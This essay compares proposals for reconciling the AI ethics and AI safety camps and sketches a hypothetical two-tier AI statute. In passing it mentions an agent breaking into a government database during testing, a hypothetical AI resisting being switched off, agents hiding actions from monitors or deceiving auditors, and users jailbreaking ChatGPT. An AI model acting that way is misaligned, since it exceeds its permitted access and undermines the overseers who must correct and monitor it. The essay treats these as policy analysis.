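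For the ethics camp, the practical result in Congress is that states can act. This is useful because states have passed most of the American laws on AI and discrimination. But people's protection then depends on where they live and how well their state enforces its laws, and New York City's experience with hiring audits is not encouraging. The safety groups' promise to defend state powers will be harder to keep if Republicans offer strong federal rules on frontier models in exchange for preemption. ARI and its partners would then have to decide whether to give up state laws on bias that they did not write.

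None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028, about half a year after the EU's postponed rules on hiring, credit and welfare take effect.

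## Which proposals for reconciliation hold up?

The American coalitions of 2026 formed around specific clauses in bills, and their members never had to explain why groups with such different fears should work together. Five proposals provide an explanation. The least demanding requires only that people support the same rule for their own reasons. Others require them to change their minds about how catastrophes happen, who is to blame or what "safety" means. The camps disagree about facts, values, resources and policy tools, so a proposal can help with one of these disagreements but not the others.

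### Agree on the rule, leave the reasons open

The least demanding proposal comes from constitutional law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about liberty and equality can still decide cases together, often by reaching an "incompletely theorised agreement". They agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. Similarly, people can support the same law protecting endangered species out of duty to nature, to keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine.

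Sunstein distinguishes this from agreement on a broad principle whose meaning people still dispute. Legislators often create agencies and tell them to make "feasible" or "reasonable" rules, and officials who took no part in the bargain must decide what those words mean. Sunstein is mainly interested in agreements about particulars, because people who reject each other's philosophy can often accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour.

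In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI. Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the problem cannot wait. Their candidates include norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, policies against AI-made disinformation, and limits on systems that secretly steer people's behaviour. Privacy campaigners object to these systems now, while some longtermists fear that a future regime could use them to make its values permanent.

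Stix and Maas support their case with three historical examples. In 2003 a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology reduced the field to a caricature. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and both superpowers had their own reasons to want the treaty.

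They acknowledge three drawbacks. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also stop a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "developers should be responsible", and so change nothing.

The EU's AI Act shows how agreement on vague principles can break down when someone has to list specific risks. A forum post, *more evidence x risk amplifies action against current ai*, cites the Act as proof that the camps agree on principles, above all that developers should provide evidence of reasonable precautions. But a draft of the later code of practice treated threats to fundamental rights as optional, although the Act's definition of systemic risk included them.

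The remedy is to agree on something more specific. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents leaves little room for reinterpretation, though people can still argue about what an incident is. A clause protecting stronger state laws is nearly as clear, and it was the demand that unions, consumer groups and safety groups shared in 2026. This approach works less well for dividing money. Both camps gain from a good reporting rule, but they compete for shares of a fixed budget, so each has a reason to hold out for more.

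### Small harms that weaken a society

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions a factual assumption that both older camps often share, that existential risks and social harms are separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

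In the second route, different AI systems damage different parts of society, and the damage spreads and reinforces itself. This does not require superintelligence. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens. If they resist, it might respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions with each round.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Forged media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

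Suppose, for illustration, that a severe shock occurs in one year out of 20, and that a healthy society would fail to recover from one such shock in 1,000. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then 1 in 20,000. If AI weakens institutions so much that society fails to recover from one shock in 100, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000, even though shocks are no more common. Repairing the institutions would reduce the risk by 90 per cent, as much as preventing nine shocks out of ten.

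One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage is permanent. Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity realistic and calls for better monitoring, but accepts that researchers still cannot measure how risks combine or tell when a society is near a threshold.

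The existential-risk camp has little reason to reject the hypothesis in principle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI step by step, traces concern about slow catastrophes back to Bostrom's work in 2002. It is harder to decide which present harms the hypothesis should cover. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to include declining shared prosperity and impaired learning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea of accumulation to everyday conversations with chatbots, though it describes its scenario as an illustration rather than evidence. If any harm can qualify through a long enough chain of events, the hypothesis no longer helps anyone choose which harms to address.

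Many in the ethics camp will also dislike the hypothesis's reason for caring about present harms. The Dutch benefits scandal ruined thousands of families, but it did not bring the Netherlands close to collapse. Someone who cared about present harms only as steps towards catastrophe would give it low priority, and probably even lower priority if the victims were too few or too powerless to cause unrest. Kasirzadeh does not say this is the only reason to prevent such harms, and accepts that some have no existential implications. The hypothesis works best as an additional argument for policies against surveillance, disinformation or fragile infrastructure, which people may already support on grounds of rights.

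### Concentrated power as the common cause

Another proposal is to focus on who controls AI instead of arguing about how capable it is. Some people close to effective altruism made this case in 2023. They argued that if language models are crude imitators of human text, a few companies are pushing unreliable products into hospitals and welfare offices. If the models are close to superintelligence, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases a small group of executives is deciding for the rest of humanity without its consent, so people who hold either view should want to restrain them. The suggested means include competition law, liability, copyright suits and limits on the research itself.

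The companies' lobbying gives this argument some support. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes how they tried to shape the EU's AI Act. Google reportedly proposed copying a phrase from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations, and Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document on how to rewrite the law. Some members of the European Parliament said technology companies were also working through shell organisations. A weaker Act would have disappointed both camps, whichever was right about extinction.

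However, the Dutch tax authority built its own risk model, so the harm didn't depend on a powerful AI company. Supporters could correctly reply that the problem was the state's power over poor families, but competition law doesn't restrain a tax office. Parents needed a court or an inspector for that. Using "power" to describe both a government office and a company in San Francisco shows that people have a similar complaint about them, more than that the harms have the same cause.

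Loss of control fits the diagnosis even less well. Ten small competing companies could lose control of a model as easily as one large company, and perhaps more easily if each fears falling behind. The remedies also conflict, because people who want to disperse power have a reason to favour open weights and people who fear misuse have a reason to oppose them.

Members of a broad campaign may also keep quiet about a risk because their allies would find it embarrassing. But they may learn things that nobody in their own circle knows, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger. The proposal is most useful for laws whose justification does not depend on a forecast. For example, someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible and someone who expects it next year can both want outside auditors to have access to company records.

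### A wider meaning for "safety"

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini want to stop treating AI ethics and AI safety as separate fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that research should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on bias and privacy would belong to AI safety as fully as work on deception or biological weapons.

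Harding and Kirk-Giannini give an explanatory reason and a practical one against limiting the definition of AI safety to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both, and a narrow definition hides this shared cause. A narrow definition also affects whom governments consult and what gets funded. It rewards researchers for adding a paragraph about future systems to an ordinary experiment, and it may let companies talk about safety while resisting rules on the products they already sell. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend shared conferences, funding for work that does not mention catastrophe, and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams in AI companies.

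They also consider the worry that work on catastrophic risk would lose priority. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduces harm more than other work does, though they suspect that it won't. This answer assumes that people can compare a small reduction in the chance of extinction with a large reduction in unfair loan refusals. The camps have been arguing about that very comparison, and a new definition gives them no better way to make it.

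The definition leaves out much of what the other camps care about, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. Harm reduction does not easily cover questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people a system has already harmed, or the view that people are owed an explanation even if it prevents nothing. The field's scope would include a researcher trying to stop the next scandal but not a Dutch parent who wanted her name cleared. It would also exclude much of the regulatory camp's work on redress.

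The proposal is therefore more convincing as advice to conference organisers and funders than as a basis for law. A broad remit can also be temporary. The remit of Britain's AI Safety Institute initially included bias, but ministers removed it 15 months later when they changed the institute's name and purpose.

### A common front against the accelerationists

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, distinguishes three sides: AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he notes that people have proposed every possible alliance of two against the third. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI is an existential threat, the accelerationist Yann LeCun sided with Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström prefers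 an alliance of ethics and safety researchers against accelerationists, because both groups of researchers want developers to proceed with caution.

The essay borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Alexander concluded that leading companies did not know how to control their systems, and that until they did, neither people worried about racism nor people worried about killer robots would get what they wanted.

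The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, has argued for the opposite grouping. In Torres' view, safety advocates and accelerationists share techno-optimistic roots, so a safety advocate who calls for a slowdown today will join the race to superintelligence as soon as the alignment problem looks solved. Häggström concedes there is some evidence for this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and kept racing, and until about 2022 many safety researchers avoided talking about slowing down. But Häggström thinks tracing where people's ideas came from is unproductive, and would rather work with them on what they now want.

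Events since then mostly support Häggström, because safety groups joined consumer groups and unions in opposing preemption. Torres may still be right that the alliance is temporary, but the laws it helps pass can outlast it. A more practical weakness is that groups with a common opponent may agree on what to block without agreeing on what to put in its place. The opponent also varies by issue. On open weights, some ethics researchers are closer to accelerationists than to the people who want to restrict publication.

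Häggström also makes the alliance harder by asking for more than cooperation. He spends much of the essay arguing that the existential risk is real, then speculates about why AI ethicists deny it. One of his suggestions is that identity politics makes it hard for them to take seriously a danger that would strike everyone equally. Few people will join an alliance whose organiser attributes their doubts to ideology. His advice to fellow safety advocates is better. He says they should talk less about generations thousands of years away, because the possible death of everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

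The factual dispute remains open partly because the two sides have seldom argued it out in detail. Häggström relies on the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that even a system with a trivial goal might seek resources and resist being switched off. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to see that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers that knowing what people consider wrong would not make a machine care about it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that there are hardly any other rigorous scholarly arguments against existential risk, though this doesn't show that the sceptics are mistaken. In the published version of his essay, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), Häggström attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstandings, which seems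 too optimistic while such a basic question is unresolved.

| Proposal | Facts | Values | Resources | Policy tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorised agreement | Sets them aside | Sets them aside | Little help | Strong where one rule serves both camps |
| Accumulative risk | Adds a plausible but untested route to catastrophe | Does not address rights | A reason to fund both, but no way to divide the money | Sector monitoring plus central oversight |
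| Concentrated power | Makes forecasts less important | Shared objection to unaccountable decisions | Supports joint campaigns | Liability and access for auditors, but not open weights |
| Wider definition of safety | Leaves them open | Assumes that people can compare all harms | Opens safety funding to more subjects | None directly |
| Common front | Asks sceptics to accept the danger | Sets most of them aside | Pools lobbying effort | Agreement on what to block |

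### The case for staying apart

All five proposals assume that more cooperation would be good, but it may not be, because two groups with different assumptions may find faults that one would miss. Suppose two teams each overlook a certain flaw in a model 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 9 per cent of the time. If they merge and their shared assumptions make them miss the same things, the figure rises to 30 per cent. Stix and Maas similarly describe diversity as generally healthy for a scientific field and advise the two communities not to merge.

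A merger may also favour the richer partner. AI safety funders expect to give many times as much in 2026 as the largest coalition on the other side gives in a year. In a joint institute, the main funders would probably choose most of the projects, so an organisation such as DAIR could lose its independence without gaining much influence. The existential-risk camp fears instead that a broad agenda would draw attention away from rare disasters and towards everyday complaints. Both fears could come true in different institutions, depending on who funds them.

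Separation has drawbacks too. A safety team that never reads ethics research may miss harm caused by its filters, and an ethics team may overlook a model's ability to deceive its auditors. Researchers can avoid these mistakes by reading each other's work and sharing tests, much as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose with critical bridging. They don't need a common budget or theory of what matters most. Roytburg and Miller say greater integration is necessary, but much of what they recommend, such as shared benchmarks and mixed review panels, would also work between separate organisations.

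### An example statute

A law could follow the same pattern, with some shared duties and separate offices for the rest. The statute below is a hypothetical example for a federal country like the United States. It combines specific rules from the first proposal with a two-level structure from Kasirzadeh, who recommends local bodies to monitor each sector and central oversight of the most advanced systems.

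| Part | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| General duties | Every developer and user of AI, including public bodies | Compensate people harmed, including by discrimination; report any unauthorised access or loss of control within 72 hours of discovering it |
| Use-based duties | Anyone using AI in decisions on jobs, credit, housing, welfare or policing | Test for unequal errors before use; give reasons; let a trained person change the result; publish yearly figures |
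| Frontier duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or that official tests find equally dangerous | Monitor agents from the start of testing; admit independent auditors; obtain approval before release |
| Budgets | Two enforcement offices | Fees from frontier developers pay for one; a fixed share of public money pays for the other |
| State law | All states | States may keep or pass stronger rules |

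Under the general duties, whoever could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost pays for it. The duties also protect companies that promptly report an honest mistake, but not those that were reckless or hid what they knew. Regulators would have to give written reasons for refusing to approve a model, and the developer could appeal to a court. The separate budgets keep model reviews from using up the time for hiring inspections.

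**A biased benefits system.** Suppose a welfare office wants to score applicants with a simple model that uses citizenship, as the Dutch tax authority's model did. The model is far too small to fall under the frontier duties, but the use-based duties apply before it scores anyone. The office tests it on 20,000 old applications from honest families, half of them from citizens. It flags 200 citizens and 600 non-citizens, so an honest non-citizen is three times as likely to be flagged. The office must correct or justify this disparity before using the model, and would struggle to justify it. If it used the model without doing either, families could demand the reasons for their scores and sue for discrimination.

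The statute would have prevented much of what the Dutch model did, but not everything in the scandal. Parliament would still have to change a benefits law that lets officials reclaim a year's payments over a missing signature, and ordinary equality law would still have to deal with officials who select every applicant of one nationality by hand.

A company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to publish its weights. Auditors find that the model is fair in housing tests and gives little help with biological weapons, but that it can break into poorly defended company networks. The regulator could delay publication for six months while software makers repair the flaws it exploits. If the model did give substantial help with biological weapons, a six-month delay would be useless and the regulator would probably refuse to allow publication.

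The statute is much weaker once a model's weights are published. Somebody may remove the safeguards, use the model to attack a hospital and disappear. The hospital could sue the developer, arguing that keeping the weights private was the cheapest precaution, but the developer would answer that the regulator had approved the release. Legislators would have to decide whether approval protects a company from such claims. If it does, victims may get nothing. If it doesn't, few companies will publish capable models, and the clinics and researchers who depend on them will have to rent closed ones.

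**A frontier agent.** During internal tests, an agent looking for health statistics breaks into a government database, as happened in Australia. The frontier duties apply even though the company has not released the model, because it has crossed the training threshold. The company's staff must monitor the agent, and once they find the intrusion, they have 72 hours to inform both the regulator and the agency that runs the database, without anyone having to prove injury first. If staff take eight weeks to discover the intrusion, the company may have met the reporting deadline but still broken its duty to monitor.

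The statute depends on the company being able to tell what its agents are doing. A reporting rule would fail against an agent that could hide its actions from every monitor, and only the power to stop training beforehand would help.

Several disputes would remain even if the statute passed. The tests need a pass mark, and someone who fears a pandemic will set it lower than someone who fears dependence on three companies. Separate budgets protect the smaller office from the larger one's deadlines, but legislators still have to choose how much each receives, and they can't derive that from a count of past victims or an estimate of future ones.

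The state-law clause also leaves room for disagreement about which rules are stronger. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stronger than a 15-day one. But if a state required developers to give university researchers their model weights to check for bias, that rule would be stronger on scrutiny and weaker on security. A judge would have to decide which kind of strength the legislators had meant.

The statute also allows companies to keep building more capable models as long as they pass the tests. Miotti and Wasil, who wanted to confine the largest training runs to a single international laboratory, would consider that reckless. An accelerationist would be outraged by the approval requirement. A campaigner against biased welfare software might question why the frontier office needed so many examiners.
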